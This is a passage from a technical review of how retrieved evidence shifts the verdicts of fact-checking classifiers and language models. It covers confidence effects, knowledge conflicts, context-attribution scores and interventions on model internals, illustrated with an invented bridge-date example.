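The random control makes this more convincing than a heat map, because it shows that the choice of components mattered. However, the improvement is only about ten answers if the rates refer to all 200 questions. These experiments concern generated answers, not class labels, and they don't separate the effects of retrieved and stored knowledge.

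Li and colleagues base the experiment on the view that attention heads retrieve information while MLPs store knowledge. A 2024 study described by Augenstein casts doubt on this division. On tasks that included fact-checking and judging whether one sentence follows from another, her group could remove most MLP neurons without significantly changing the predictions. The group suggests that attention weights may also encode knowledge. A score that attributed whatever came through attention to the passages and whatever came through MLPs to memory would therefore be unreliable. In 2025, her group compared methods for resolving conflicts between passages and memory, including some that intervened directly on the model's internals, and found that none was clearly best.

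A developer could test components in the bridge classifier by recording selected heads' outputs in a run without passages and inserting them into a run with passages. If the probability of "refuted" fell from 0.80 to 0.45, those heads would account for 0.35 of the 0.50 shift. But the rest of the model would receive a combination of internal values that occurs in neither normal run. Duplicates could also hide an effect again. If the date from A travelled through one set of heads and the date from B through another, replacing either set alone might leave the probability unchanged.

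## When retrieved knowledge changes a prediction, and why

Removing the passages from the bridge classifier's input shows that they caused the change from "supported" to "refuted". It doesn't show which property of the passages mattered, or why the classifier might ignore equally good passages on another claim. An answer to "why" can give a correlate, a cause or a mechanism.

A correlate is a property that tends to accompany larger shifts. For example, passages from fact-checking websites might move verdicts further than other passages, but they may also be shorter and more direct. A cause is a property that alters the shift when a researcher changes only that property, for instance by printing a different website's name above the same passage. A mechanism is the series of steps inside the model that turns the passage into a new label. Researchers get evidence for a mechanism by changing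 the model's components, as Li and colleagues did when they weakened attention heads. Most studies of which predictions shift have found correlates, and a few have found causes.

### How confident the model already was

Retrieved passages change confident predictions less often, partly because of arithmetic. This would be true even if the classifier gave passages the same weight on every claim. Suppose the passages add 1.5 to the log-odds of the correct label. A label that starts at a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.82, but one that starts at 0.95 rises only to 0.99. With two labels, the prediction changes from wrong to right only if the correct label started between 0.18 and 0.50. Misleading passages of the same strength make a correct prediction wrong only if the correct label started between 0.50 and 0.82.

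*Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) reports this pattern for question answering with Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The model replaced its own answer with one from the retrieved text about 42% of the time when a score for how well it could answer unaided was below 0.3, and 4% of the time when the score was above 0.7. The paper describes a sharp transition and suggests trusting the model's memory above 0.7. But with only three groups of questions, a gradual decline could produce similar figures.

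Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, asked seven language models to fact-check each claim repeatedly without evidence, and counted a model as confident if all its verdicts agreed. They then gave the model accurate evidence if it was wrong and misleading evidence if it was right. They made evidence misleading by swapping names and other key details or by rewriting the content.

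| Model | Wrong verdicts corrected: confident | Wrong verdicts corrected: uncertain | Right verdicts kept: confident | Right verdicts kept: uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.75% | 66.99% | 71.70% | 44.05% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.65% | 60.02% | 56.33% | 48.50% |
| Phi-4 | 42.76% | 58.57% | 49.43% | 48.84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.75% | 47.37% | 50.59% | 60.82% |
| Mistral-7B | 26.36% | 27.26% | 71.59% | 55.76% |
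| GPT-4o-mini | 24.73% | 57.59% | 40.23% | 25.33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.80% | 40.16% | 29.95% | 33.00% |

Every model corrected its errors more often when it was uncertain, although the difference for Mistral-7B was less than a point. Given misleading evidence, five models kept more of their correct verdicts when they were confident, but Qwen3-32B and Llama 3 8B kept fewer. Qwen3-32B was correct but uncertain on only about 3% of claims, so its opposite result may come from an unusual set of claims.

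Chance inflates the effect of uncertainty here. A model counted as uncertain only if its verdict had already varied without evidence, so some of its verdicts would have changed again regardless of the evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues' fact-checker also sometimes gave different verdicts on identical requests, though its verdicts varied less when a single loaded copy of the model handled every request. Repeating each request without evidence would show how often verdicts change by chance.

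Because Sun and colleagues supplied the evidence, the changes beyond this background rate are effects of the evidence. They measured confidence but didn't vary it, so its link to these changes is only a correlation. The claims a model is sure about may also be better known or more simply worded. Changes in log-odds, unlike verdicts alone, could show whether confident models give passages less weight or merely start further from the point where the label changes.

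None of the seven models dates from 2026, but retrieved evidence can still make newer models change correct verdicts to wrong ones, as it did with Claude Opus 4.8 in Usmanova and colleagues' test. Their totals don't show how confident the model was in those verdicts before it saw the evidence.

### An early attempt to predict when retrieval is needed

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Thrust*, tried to predict from the input alone whether a model needed retrieved knowledge. They ran about 200 examples through the model, took the vector it produced for each in its last layer, and grouped the vectors from each class into clusters. A new input $q$ with vector $f(q)$ then gets the score

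$$s(q) = \left\| \frac{1}{NK} \sum_{l=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|C_{kl}|}{\|d_{kl}\|^2} \cdot \frac{d_{kl}}{\|d_{kl}\|} \right\|, \qquad d_{kl} = m_{kl} - f(q),$$

where $N$ is the number of classes, $K$ the number of clusters per class, $m_{kl}$ the centre of a cluster and $|C_{kl}|$ the number of examples in it. Each cluster pulls on the input much as gravity would, more strongly if it is large and less strongly if it is far away. The score is low when every cluster is distant or when the pulls cancel out. Zhao and colleagues took a low score as a sign that the model lacked the necessary knowledge, and retrieved text only for those inputs.

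They compared using Thrust to choose which inputs get retrieval with choosing them at random, for 25%, 50% or 75% of inputs. With retrieval for 25% of inputs, a 3-billion-parameter question-answering model reached 79.1% on BoolQ with Thrust and 68.1% with random selection. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, its F1 was 68.3 with Thrust and 39.2 with random selection.

Thrust must have retrieved knowledge for more than a quarter of the questions to get its TriviaQA result. Under random selection, F1 rose by 13.6 points with each additional quarter, which implies a score of about 25.6 with no retrieval. Retrieving for a quarter of the questions could add at most 25 points, even if every one of those answers went from completely wrong to perfect, but Thrust added about 43. This is probably because Zhao and colleagues chose the threshold using the same examples that had formed the clusters.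 New inputs probably lie further from the cluster centres, so more than a quarter of them would score below the threshold and trigger retrieval. The comparison therefore exaggerates how well Thrust selects inputs.

At the 25% setting, Thrust also did slightly worse than random selection on the harder part of ARC, a set of science questions. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to questions about plans or opinions, which Wikipedia does little to help answer. Any score computed before retrieval can't reflect whether the retriever will find something useful. Thrust uses the model's internal vectors, but it provides only a correlate of the need for retrieval, because nobody changed those vectors to see whether the need changed with them.

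### Whether the retrieved text is relevant

Real search results often don't settle the claim being checked. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built DRUID, a dataset of 5,490 pairs of real claims and evidence, mostly from web searches. Annotators judged whether each piece of evidence was relevant and whether it supported or refuted the claim. About half of the automatically retrieved pieces took no clear position or contained too little information.

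*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared how 11 language models respond to relevant, conflicting and irrelevant text, using DRUID, Natural Questions and CounterFact, a set of simple facts with altered versions. With relevant or conflicting text, a model scored 1 if it gave the answer the text favoured and 0 otherwise. With irrelevant text, it scored 1 if it kept the answer it had given without any text.

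This score measures whether the model gave the desired answer, not how much the text changed its answer. If a model has already memorised a fact that the text states, the score is 1 even if the text had no effect. This must be common on CounterFact, because every model in the benchmark had memorised at least 70% of the underlying facts. A second measure in CUB, based on changes in probability, is closer to a contribution score.

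The benchmark also tested seven techniques for improving how models use text, including fine-tuning, new prompts and changes to attention heads. None was best for both useful and irrelevant text. On Natural Questions, a fine-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion parameters followed relevant and conflicting text in 74.22% of cases on average, but kept its own answer in only 46.28% of cases with irrelevant text. A 7-billion-parameter model that checked relevance and faithfulness in separate steps scored 59.14% and 73.32% respectively. Making a model more responsive to its passages can evidently also make it more easily distracted by irrelevant ones.

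Among models that also followed relevant text well, the best score on DRUID for resisting irrelevant text was 94.12%. But only 0.4% of the DRUID test pairs contain irrelevant text, so this score means 16 correct answers out of 17.

CUB provides causal evidence where the researchers chose or altered the text, as they did for Natural Questions and CounterFact. For DRUID, they sorted real evidence by the annotators' judgements, so the groups may also differ in their claims.

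Qiang and colleagues report higher average classification accuracy with retrieval than without it, but the comparison involves different underlying models. Their tests of filtering are more informative. With Llama 3 8B, the best filter raised average accuracy across seven classification datasets from 82.18% to 83.88%, and replacing the filtered sentences with random ones lowered accuracy substantially. Both tests changed the retrieved text, so they support the claim that its content affects accuracy. The experiments in which ERNIE did equally well on some tasks with random facts do not support that claim.

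They also tested whether a model could identify harmful sentences in advance. On product reviews, the language model itself found only 11.6% of the harmful sentences when asked directly. A model with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on labelled examples, found all of them, and 86% of the sentences it flagged were harmful. An input and a retrieved sentence together can therefore contain enough information to predict harm, even if the classifier can't identify the harm when asked.

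But because the "harmful" label depends on the model's perplexity, a sentence that makes the model doubt a wrong answer could also count as harmful, so the filter may remove some useful corrections.

### Agreement and conflict with what the model holds

Retrieved text that agrees with the model's own verdict can strengthen that verdict but shouldn't change the label. A label change normally requires a conflict between the two, which is why many researchers create conflicts deliberately. The verdicts Llama 3.1 8B gave without seeing evidence conflicted with 97.41% of the supporting evidence in CounterFact and 71.16% of the refuting evidence in ConflictQA, both synthetic datasets, and with 58.09% of the supporting evidence in DRUID, which contains real retrieved evidence. These figures show that conflicts are less common in retrieved data than in synthetic data, but not that they are rare,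 as Hagström and colleagues describe them.

The DRUID researchers measured the effect of evidence with a score called accumulated context usage (ACU). For each of the labels "true", "false" and "none", they compare the probability without evidence, $p_0$, with the probability given the evidence, $p_E$:

$$\Delta_t = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_E(t) - p_0(t)}{1 - p_0(t)} & \text{if } p_E(t) \ge p_0(t) \\[2ex] \dfrac{p_E(t) - p_0(t)}{p_0(t)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

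The rescaling divides each change in probability by the largest change possible in that direction. ACU is the average of the three rescaled changes, with the sign reversed for labels that the evidence doesn't favour. Suppose refuting evidence raises "false" from 0.30 to 0.80, lowers "true" from 0.50 to 0.10 and lowers "none" from 0.20 to 0.10. The rescaled changes are 0.71, −0.80 and −0.50, so ACU is 0.67. A negative ACU means that the probabilities moved, on average, against the evidence, which the researchers call context repulsion.

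Calculating ACU requires the position of the evidence but not the true label of the claim, so ACU can show how far a model followed wrong evidence. The score still depends on the starting probability, although the rescaling is meant to reduce this dependence. If evidence adds 1.5 to a label's log-odds, the rescaled rise is 0.15 from a start of 0.05, 0.64 from 0.50 and 0.77 from 0.95. A factor can therefore correlate with ACU only because it tends to occur where the model already favours the label the evidence supports.

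On the synthetic datasets, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B followed supporting evidence much more than refuting evidence, and refuting evidence often produced a negative ACU. On DRUID, repulsion was rare and the models followed supporting evidence less strongly. Hagström and colleagues suggest that text made from templates or written by language models has unusual properties that affect how models use it. A developer who tested a fact-checker only on synthetic conflicts could therefore misjudge how it handles search results.

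It is also unclear whether models are less likely to follow conflicting text when they remember an answer strongly. In CUB, the rank correlation between the probability of a model's unaided answer and its score on conflicting text was −0.44 for CounterFact, so models followed the text less when their own answer was more probable. But the correlation was 0.09 for Natural Questions and 0.26 for DRUID. These correlations combine results from different models, so they may partly reflect differences between the models. The tasks also differ. In DRUID, the right response to conflicting text is often "none", so the model must give up its own verdict without adopting the opposite one.

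More recent experiments show that wrong context can mislead a model even when it knows the answer. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) gave wrong contexts to Qwen and Llama models on questions they had answered correctly unaided. The Qwen model then answered only 8.2% correctly and the Llama model 12.0%, even though the instructions allowed them to use their own knowledge. Because the models had been right without the wrong contexts, this is evidence that the contexts caused the errors. Augenstein describes related work from her group in which conflicts between retrieved text and memory often led models to favour the text in claim verification, while models relied more on memory in commonsense question answering, where conflicts were fewer.

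The age of the information may also matter. Sun and colleagues tested claims about events that happened after the models' training ended. Llama 3 8B corrected 94.81% of its confident errors on these claims, compared with 30.80% in the main test. The researchers conclude that models generally accept new information more readily than they revise wrong beliefs, although Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4 showed the opposite pattern. But every claim about a new event was true, so a model that tends to answer "supported" whenever it receives evidence would also do well. Adding false claims about the same events would show whether Llama has this tendency.

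### Length, difficulty and source

Length, readability and word overlap are easy to measure, but each predicts little on its own. For ordinary models in CUB, longer relevant text was associated with slightly lower scores on Natural Questions, with a rank correlation of −0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in ranks. On relevant DRUID evidence, the correlations were −0.08 for length and 0.01 for overlap between claim and evidence. Correlations with readability were also low. BiMind's results also provide no evidence that closer neighbours help more.

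One reason may be that the effect of length isn't linear. Qiang and colleagues gave their classifier between zero and ten retrieved sentences, and accuracy rose and then fell as they added more. But the retriever had ranked the added sentences lower, so a fair test of length would add neutral filler around the same useful sentences instead.

The source of the evidence was a better predictor in the DRUID study. Both models followed refuting evidence more closely when it came from a fact-checking website. Hagström and colleagues suggest that such articles discuss claims directly, in assertive language and with several arguments. They state that their correlations do not establish causation. Fact-checking articles may also reveal the verdict. In addition, they may tend to concern claims that the model already considered false, which would raise ACU even if the model did not respond to the source.

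*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) uses the kind of experiment needed to separate such explanations. It takes a decision based on several pieces of evidence and changes only how the prompt presents them. One version restates facts such as each source's track record in prose, another organises them as a record, and a third adds a rule for weighing the evidence. A control version adds irrelevant material of matching length. For source reliability, adding the rule had a larger effect than changing from prose to a record. The result is causal, but it concerns an explicit instruction to weigh sources, so it doesn't show that a model reacts to the name of a fact-checking website when the prompt doesn't mention reliability.

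Some preferences for particular kinds of text seem to come from training. In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) compared models before and after several stages of fine-tuning. They measured how well a property such as length separated examples where a model gave the answer supported by the context from examples where it didn't. During supervised fine-tuning, when models learn from example responses, the models became more likely to use text that was short, fluent and similar to the question.

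The next stage, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It reversed these tendencies in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters but strengthened the preference for similar text in one with 8 billion. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute the difference to the training pairs. In the larger model's data, the preferred responses were more similar to the question and much easier to read. But the two models also differ in size, and the explanation fitted the fact-checking results on DRUID less well than the question-answering results.

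Comparing the same model before and after a training stage gives good evidence that the stage changed its behaviour. It doesn't show that the model responds to fluency or length itself, because short, fluent texts may also state their facts more clearly.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

Most of these correlates could become causal findings if researchers changed one factor at a time and assigned the changes at random.

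| Factor | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | How often extra training repeats an invented fact | The claim and the passages |
| Relevance | Whether the passage contains the deciding sentence | The claim, topic and length |
| Conflict | Whether the deciding fact agrees with the model's verdict | The claim and the rest of the passage |
| Length | The amount of neutral filler | The deciding sentence and its position |
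| Difficulty | The sentence structure and vocabulary | The facts and the length |
| Source | The website's name | The text of the passage |

Confidence is the hardest factor to vary experimentally. A researcher could invent several hundred bridges and train a model on statements of their opening dates, repeating some dates once and others a hundred times. The researcher would then give the model a passage with a different date for each bridge. Du and colleagues found that familiar entities were less susceptible to context, which suggests that the passages would flip fewer of the dates the model had seen most often. If the log-odds changed by the same amount for all the bridges, the familiar dates would flip less often only because the model started out more confident in them. A smaller change for the familiar dates would show that training had made the model give the passages less weight.

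The factors may also interact. For example, a website's name might matter only when the model is uncertain, and an experiment that varied the name only on claims the model classified confidently would miss this. Researchers would need to test the factors in combination and repeat identical requests to estimate how often predictions change even when the input stays the same.

If changing only the website's name shifted the margin, researchers could then look for the mechanism by swapping attention heads' outputs between the runs with the original and changed names. This could show which heads carry the effect of the source.

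## Can a score separate what the model knew from what it used?

Suppose the bridge classifier had learned in training that the bridge opened in 1934. It might then give "refuted" a probability of 0.80 with or without the passages. The with/without difference would be zero, just as it would be if the passages were unrelated to the bridge.

Researchers disagree about whether this zero is a mistake. Cohen-Wang and colleagues look for the parts of a context that led the model to make a statement. If the model produced the statement from memory, they want their method to credit no part of the context, although they concede that users may find a low score for a supporting passage unintuitive. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) treats the low score as a failure. Its example is a documentation page that correctly states that a command works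 in version 1 of pandas, a data-analysis library. If the model can state this from memory, the page may score close to zero, and a system that discards low-scoring text would remove the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

The zero correctly shows that the output would not change without the passage, but it doesn't show whether the passage helped produce the output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes the general problem, which philosophers call overdetermination. When two causes are each enough to produce an effect, removing either one changes nothing, so tests based on removal miss both. The philosopher David Lewis held that an event is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it, but that an event can also be a cause when the effect would have happened anyway.

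Passages A and B caused the same difficulty because they duplicated each other, but a researcher can delete both. Memory can duplicate a passage too, and changing the prompt doesn't remove it from the model. It's also possible that memory settled the label and the passage was an unused backup, which philosophers call preemption. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes overdetermining causes as ones that contribute to an effect without being necessary for it. The question here is whether the passage contributed, and deleting it only tests whether it was necessary.

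### Teaching a model what its passages contain

Trinh and colleagues controlled what the model knew by comparing three open models with copies fine-tuned on a collection of cybersecurity texts. On multiple-choice questions without any context, fine-tuning raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% and Qwen3 8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%. For each of 1,987 questions, they then built a context from six text segments, three from the fine-tuning collection and three from a collection held out of fine-tuning. GPT-4o joined the shuffled segments into one continuous document.

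They tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TokenShapley and TracLLM. The last of these repeatedly splits a context in half and keeps the parts with the largest effects, either alone or when removed. To judge a method's top-ranked segments, they measured the base model's accuracy with no context, with all of it, with only the top segments and with everything except them:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{top only}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{all}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{all}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{all but top}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{all}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}$$

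The combined score is the square root of the product of the two. Consistency measures how closely a method's rankings on the base model and on the fine-tuned copy agree, with most of the weight on the highest ranks. Identical rankings score 1. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B when only the top segment counts.

| Method | Sufficiency | Necessity | Combined | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
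| ContextCite | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| TokenShapley | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| AttriBoT | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| TracLLM | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.36 |

TracLLM had the best combined score in seven of nine settings, but its rankings were among the least consistent. The accuracy figures may be based on very few questions, because for Llama, all 18 sufficiency and necessity values of ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM are multiples of one eighth. This would happen if the context gave the base model a net gain of only eight correct answers, although rounding accuracies to whole percentage points could also explain it.

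Consistency ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 across all models and methods. Two random orderings of six segments would average about 0.32 on this measure, so some of the rankings from before and after fine-tuning agreed little more than chance would predict. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the scores depend on the model's knowledge as well as on the context. In support of this, scores based on the response's probability fell after fine-tuning, while those of TokenShapley, which compares internal representations, barely changed. But a noisy method would also give inconsistent rankings, and a copy fine-tuned on unrelated text would have shown how much of the change was noise.

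The consistency measure is also based on a disputed assumption, that a segment's score should stay the same once the model has learned the segment's content. Anyone who thinks the score should reflect how much the model depends on the segment would expect it to fall.

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether they could tell from the scores where a segment came from. They turned each method's scores into guesses, broadly by assigning low-scoring segments to the fine-tuning collection. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for random guessing, and no choice of threshold helped.

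However, the methods had little chance of success on this test, because it used only questions that the fine-tuned copy answered correctly without any context. The copy therefore needed neither kind of segment. The labels also record which collection a text came from, not whether the model used it. The result shows that contribution scores can't recover a passage's origin, but it doesn't show that they misjudge how the model used the passage.

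The usual quality checks can't make this distinction either, because they compare the scores with the effects of deleting text. ContextCite reached a rank correlation of 0.97 on one of these checks, for Llama on one dataset. But if the model has already learned a passage's content, deleting the passage changes nothing, so a score of zero is correct by these checks. The sufficiency and necessity measures also rely on deletion, but they partly avoid the problem because they use the base model, which wasn't trained on the texts.

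### Changing a fact and asking again

Abbas and colleagues tested whether generated answers came from memory by editing the retrieved passages. They asked five Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B to answer 800 questions, each with five passages. They found a value, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages and asked again. They attributed the claim to the passages if the model gave the new value, and to memory if it repeated the old one. With edited passages, Qwen2.5 7B wrote that the first iPhone came out in 1967, but it still dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1037 when the passages gave 1866.

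Memory accounted for 1.2% of claims in the smallest Qwen model, 13.3% in the largest (14 billion parameters), and 15.7% in Llama. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as claims from the passages.

An earlier version of the experiment gave much higher rates because it changed the passages' text but not their titles. If an edit changed 2016 to 2029, a model could still read the correct year in the title "2016 Summer Olympics", and the procedure would count its answer as memory. Human annotators disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, 15 of them for this reason. Editing the titles too, and dropping cases where the question contained the value, lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

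The corrected rates still depend on how far the edit moves the date. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate was 4.6% when the new date was 2 to 5 years from the true one, 8.2% at the default distance of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date may simply be good judgement, and Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that "resistance to contradicting evidence" describes their measure better than provenance does.

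The largest Qwen model's answers often gave the edited value but also included the true one and a note that the source looked wrong. The researchers count these answers as coming from the passages, and excluding them would raise this model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Three people annotated 120 of the model's answers in a new round, and their majority label matched the automatic one 82.8% of the time. Most disagreements were over answers that followed the passage while disputing it, which the annotators attributed to memory.

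### Which signals detected memory

The researchers used the same claims to test ten signals, including one they had designed. They scored each signal by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen claim from memory above a randomly chosen claim from the passages. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. The averages below cover all six models.

| What the signal measures | Mean AUROC |
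|---|---|
| Change at the disputed value when the passages are removed | 0.79 |
| The same change over the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.61 |
| Whether a passage entails the claim, according to a separate model | 0.51 |

These figures rest on few claims from memory, ranging from 6 for the smallest model to 70 for Llama. On two other datasets, Qwen2.5 7B produced only 4 and 3 such claims, too few to test any detector.

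After the edit, none of the passages that Qwen2.5 7B cited for its 35 claims from memory contained the value it gave, so a good entailment checker should have detected the contradiction. The checkers tested were evidently poor at comparing dates. Abbas and colleagues argue that entailment checking has a structural problem, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That problem is serious in ordinary use, but it can't explain the checkers' failure here.

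The most successful signal, the change between runs with and without the passages, however, seems to work mainly by detecting whether the model could already answer correctly without them. The model's uncertainty without the passages was about as informative as this change. Measurements taken at the disputed value with the passages present were no better than chance for five of the six models.

Whether a model can answer from memory is a poor predictor of whether it will do so when given passages. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the original value unaided for 220 claims, but after the edit it followed the passages on 191 of them and repeated the original value on 29. Among the 205 claims where it couldn't produce the original value unaided, it gave that value 6 times. Within the group of 220, the AUROC fell to 0.65.

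Even those 191 cases don't prove that the passages produced the original answers. The edit creates a conflict between the passage and what the model learned, and the model may use the passage differently when the two agree. The table illustrates this problem with three invented versions of the bridge classifier, all of which learned the date in training. It gives the probability each version assigns to "refuted" for the claim that the bridge opened in 1931.

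| How the classifier works | No passages | Passages say 1934 | Passages say 1931 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses memory | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Uses the passages whenever it has them | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Uses memory unless the passages disagree | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Deleting the passages has the same effect on all three classifiers. Editing the date distinguishes the one that always uses memory, but the other two respond the same way, even though only one of them used the passages to reach its original verdict.

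### Reading the source from internal activations

Measuring inside the original run avoids the artificial conflict. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer came from memory or context. They removed a name from the passage if the model could recall it unaided and left it in otherwise, so that each training example had only one source available. The probes reached an F1 of up to 0.96. Classifiers given only the wording of the passages reached about 0.66, so some of the probes' success may come from the wording.

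When both sources were sufficient, the probe assigned 87.1% of answers to the context. Brink and colleagues argue that the probe must therefore be detecting more than whether the model has stored the fact. This seems right, but the probe might be detecting that a relevant passage contains the answer, which was also true in all of these cases. Nobody has an independent record of which source the model used for each answer. Qwen2.5 7B followed the edited passages on almost the same share of known claims (87%), but the tests differ so much that this may be a coincidence.

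Information that a probe can read may also have no effect on the output. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave models false statements, such as that grass is purple, presented either as definite or as an unverified rumour. They found a direction in the activations that encodes this difference and swapped the values along it between matching prompts. In Qwen2.5 7B, the swaps scored 68% on a scale where a complete reversal would score 200%, because the score adds the effects of swapping both ways. The average swap therefore closed about a third of the gap in how often the model followed the false statement. Swaps along random directions had almost no effect.

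In another experiment, a direction learned from questions about one kind of place separated definite statements from rumours almost perfectly on questions about another kind. But changing the activations along that direction at any single layer had an effect of at most 0.038, while changing the wording had an effect of 0.45 to 0.49. So swapping naturally occurring values gives better evidence of use than reading them with a probe. But Shih and colleagues only made swaps where context and memory conflicted, so their results don't show which source a model uses when the two agree.

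### From answers to labels

The multiple-choice results should carry over to classifiers fairly directly, because choosing an option is much like choosing a label. The editing test is harder to transfer. A model that dates the iPhone to 1967 must have taken the year from the edited passage, because it would be very unlikely to produce that year otherwise. A fact-checker chooses from only two or three labels, so it could return "supported" because of its memory, the passages, the wording of the claim or a general preference for that label.

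True claims are also hard to test because a claim such as "The bridge opened in 1934" contains the value that the test would change in the passages. Abbas and colleagues exclude questions that contain this value because the model can read it in the question, and their rule would exclude every true claim of this kind. A developer could keep these claims and measure changes in log-odds, but would also need to test edited passages on false claims to separate reliance on the passages from a preference for one label.

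In a classifier, the disputed token is easy to find because it is the label. The ordinary with/without difference therefore already resembles the best signal in the table. It would presumably share that signal's weakness and mostly reflect the classifier's confidence before retrieval.

It's also harder to establish that a classifier doesn't know something. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that small models which almost never produced certain facts, such as a book's author, still tended to prefer the right answer to a random wrong one. A classifier only has to choose between labels, so knowledge too weak to produce a date might still be enough to determine the label. In that case, asking the underlying model for the date would understate what the classifier knows.

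### Neighbours from the classifier's own training set

When a classifier retrieves from its own training data, as BiMind does, memory and retrieval overlap completely. Training has already adjusted the weights of BiMind's content head using every text that BiMind can retrieve. It also used the neighbours' labels, which the retrieved embeddings don't include. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe this head's output as what the model believes without external knowledge. If a sound measure replaced VoX and gave a result close to zero, the neighbours might be useless, or the content head might already have learned the information they contain.

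Separating these possibilities requires removing the neighbours from the weights as well as from retrieval. Let $m(w, r)$ be the margin of the true label, where $w$ is 1 if the model trained on the neighbours and $r$ is 1 if it retrieves them. The effect of retrieval is

$$m(1,1) - m(1,0)$$

for a model that trained on them and

$$m(0,1) - m(0,0)$$

for one that didn't. If only the second difference is large, the neighbours are informative but redundant. A developer could estimate both by splitting the training data in half, training on one half and retrieving from each half in turn, then exchanging the halves. This requires several models per half, because training noise can easily swamp the effect on a single input.

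The comparison shows what the neighbours could contribute to a model that lacked them, but not whether the original model used its weights or the retrieved copies when both were available.

### A test with known answers

To settle that question, researchers need classifiers whose use of the passages is known in advance, so they could build the three bridge classifiers as actual systems. One would never pass the retrieved text to the part that chooses the label. Another would take the date from the passages whenever any were retrieved. The third would compare the passages with its memory, and the passages would affect the label only when the two disagreed. If the bridges were invented, each system's memory would contain only the dates its builders had put there.

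The researchers would then apply a proposed score to cases where memory and passages agree. A score that measures use should be positive for the classifier that takes its date from the passages and zero for the other two. A score based only on the classifiers' probabilities with and without the passages can't distinguish them, because those probabilities are the same for all three.

A score based on the classifier's internal values might separate what the model knew from what it used. In the run with agreeing passages, a researcher could replace the signal that carries the passages' date to the label with the signal from unrelated text, while holding everything else at its original value. The classifier then couldn't fall back on memory or react to a conflict, so the margin should fall only if the classifier had used the passages to choose the label.

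Language models don't have such neatly separated parts, so passing this test would be only a first step. The score would next have to work on models trained either to ignore or to follow passages about facts they already know, with both kinds of model equally confident before retrieval. Abbas and colleagues obtained 0.65 on claims the model already knew, which gives a rough idea of how far current signals are from doing this.

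## Does a contribution score explain the model's reasoning?

A score that passed this test would show that a classifier used its passages, but not how. The classifier might compare a passage's facts with the claim, or it might only detect that the passage is worded like a debunking article.

Defenders of contribution scores argue that the difference between a classifier's output with and without the retrieved passages is already an explanation, because it shows what the classifier would have done without them. David Lewis's account of causation is based on counterfactuals of this kind. The difference also comes from an experiment on the classifier, so it doesn't depend on how convincing an explanation sounds. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* that accuracy alone can't show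 whether a verdict depends on its evidence, so researchers have to remove the evidence and see whether the verdict changes.

Critics reply that the score measures only how much the output changed. Many different calculations could produce the same change, and a reader who asks why the classifier chose "refuted" usually wants to know which one did.

### Two classifiers with the same scores

Suppose a test set has one passage for each claim. The passages for false claims all come from debunking sites and contain the word "hoax". Those for true claims come from ordinary news reports and never contain it. One classifier compares the claim with the passage. Another ignores the claim and answers "refuted" if the passage contains "hoax" and "supported" if it doesn't.

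Without a passage, both classifiers give each label a probability of 0.50. With a passage, both give the correct label 0.90. The passage therefore contributes 0.40 in probability, 0.85 bits or 2.20 in log-odds on every test input for both classifiers. Leave-one-out and Shapley values are also identical, because there is only one passage to score.

Testing the two classifiers on new inputs can show how they differ. Suppose a debunking passage reads, "The 1931 opening date is a hoax. The bridge opened in 1934." The table shows the probability each classifier gives to "refuted".

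| Claim | Passage | Classifier that compares | Classifier that looks for "hoax" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1931 | None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Opened in 1931 | Both sentences | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Opened in 1934 | Both sentences | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Opened in 1931 | Second sentence only | 0.90 | 0.10 |

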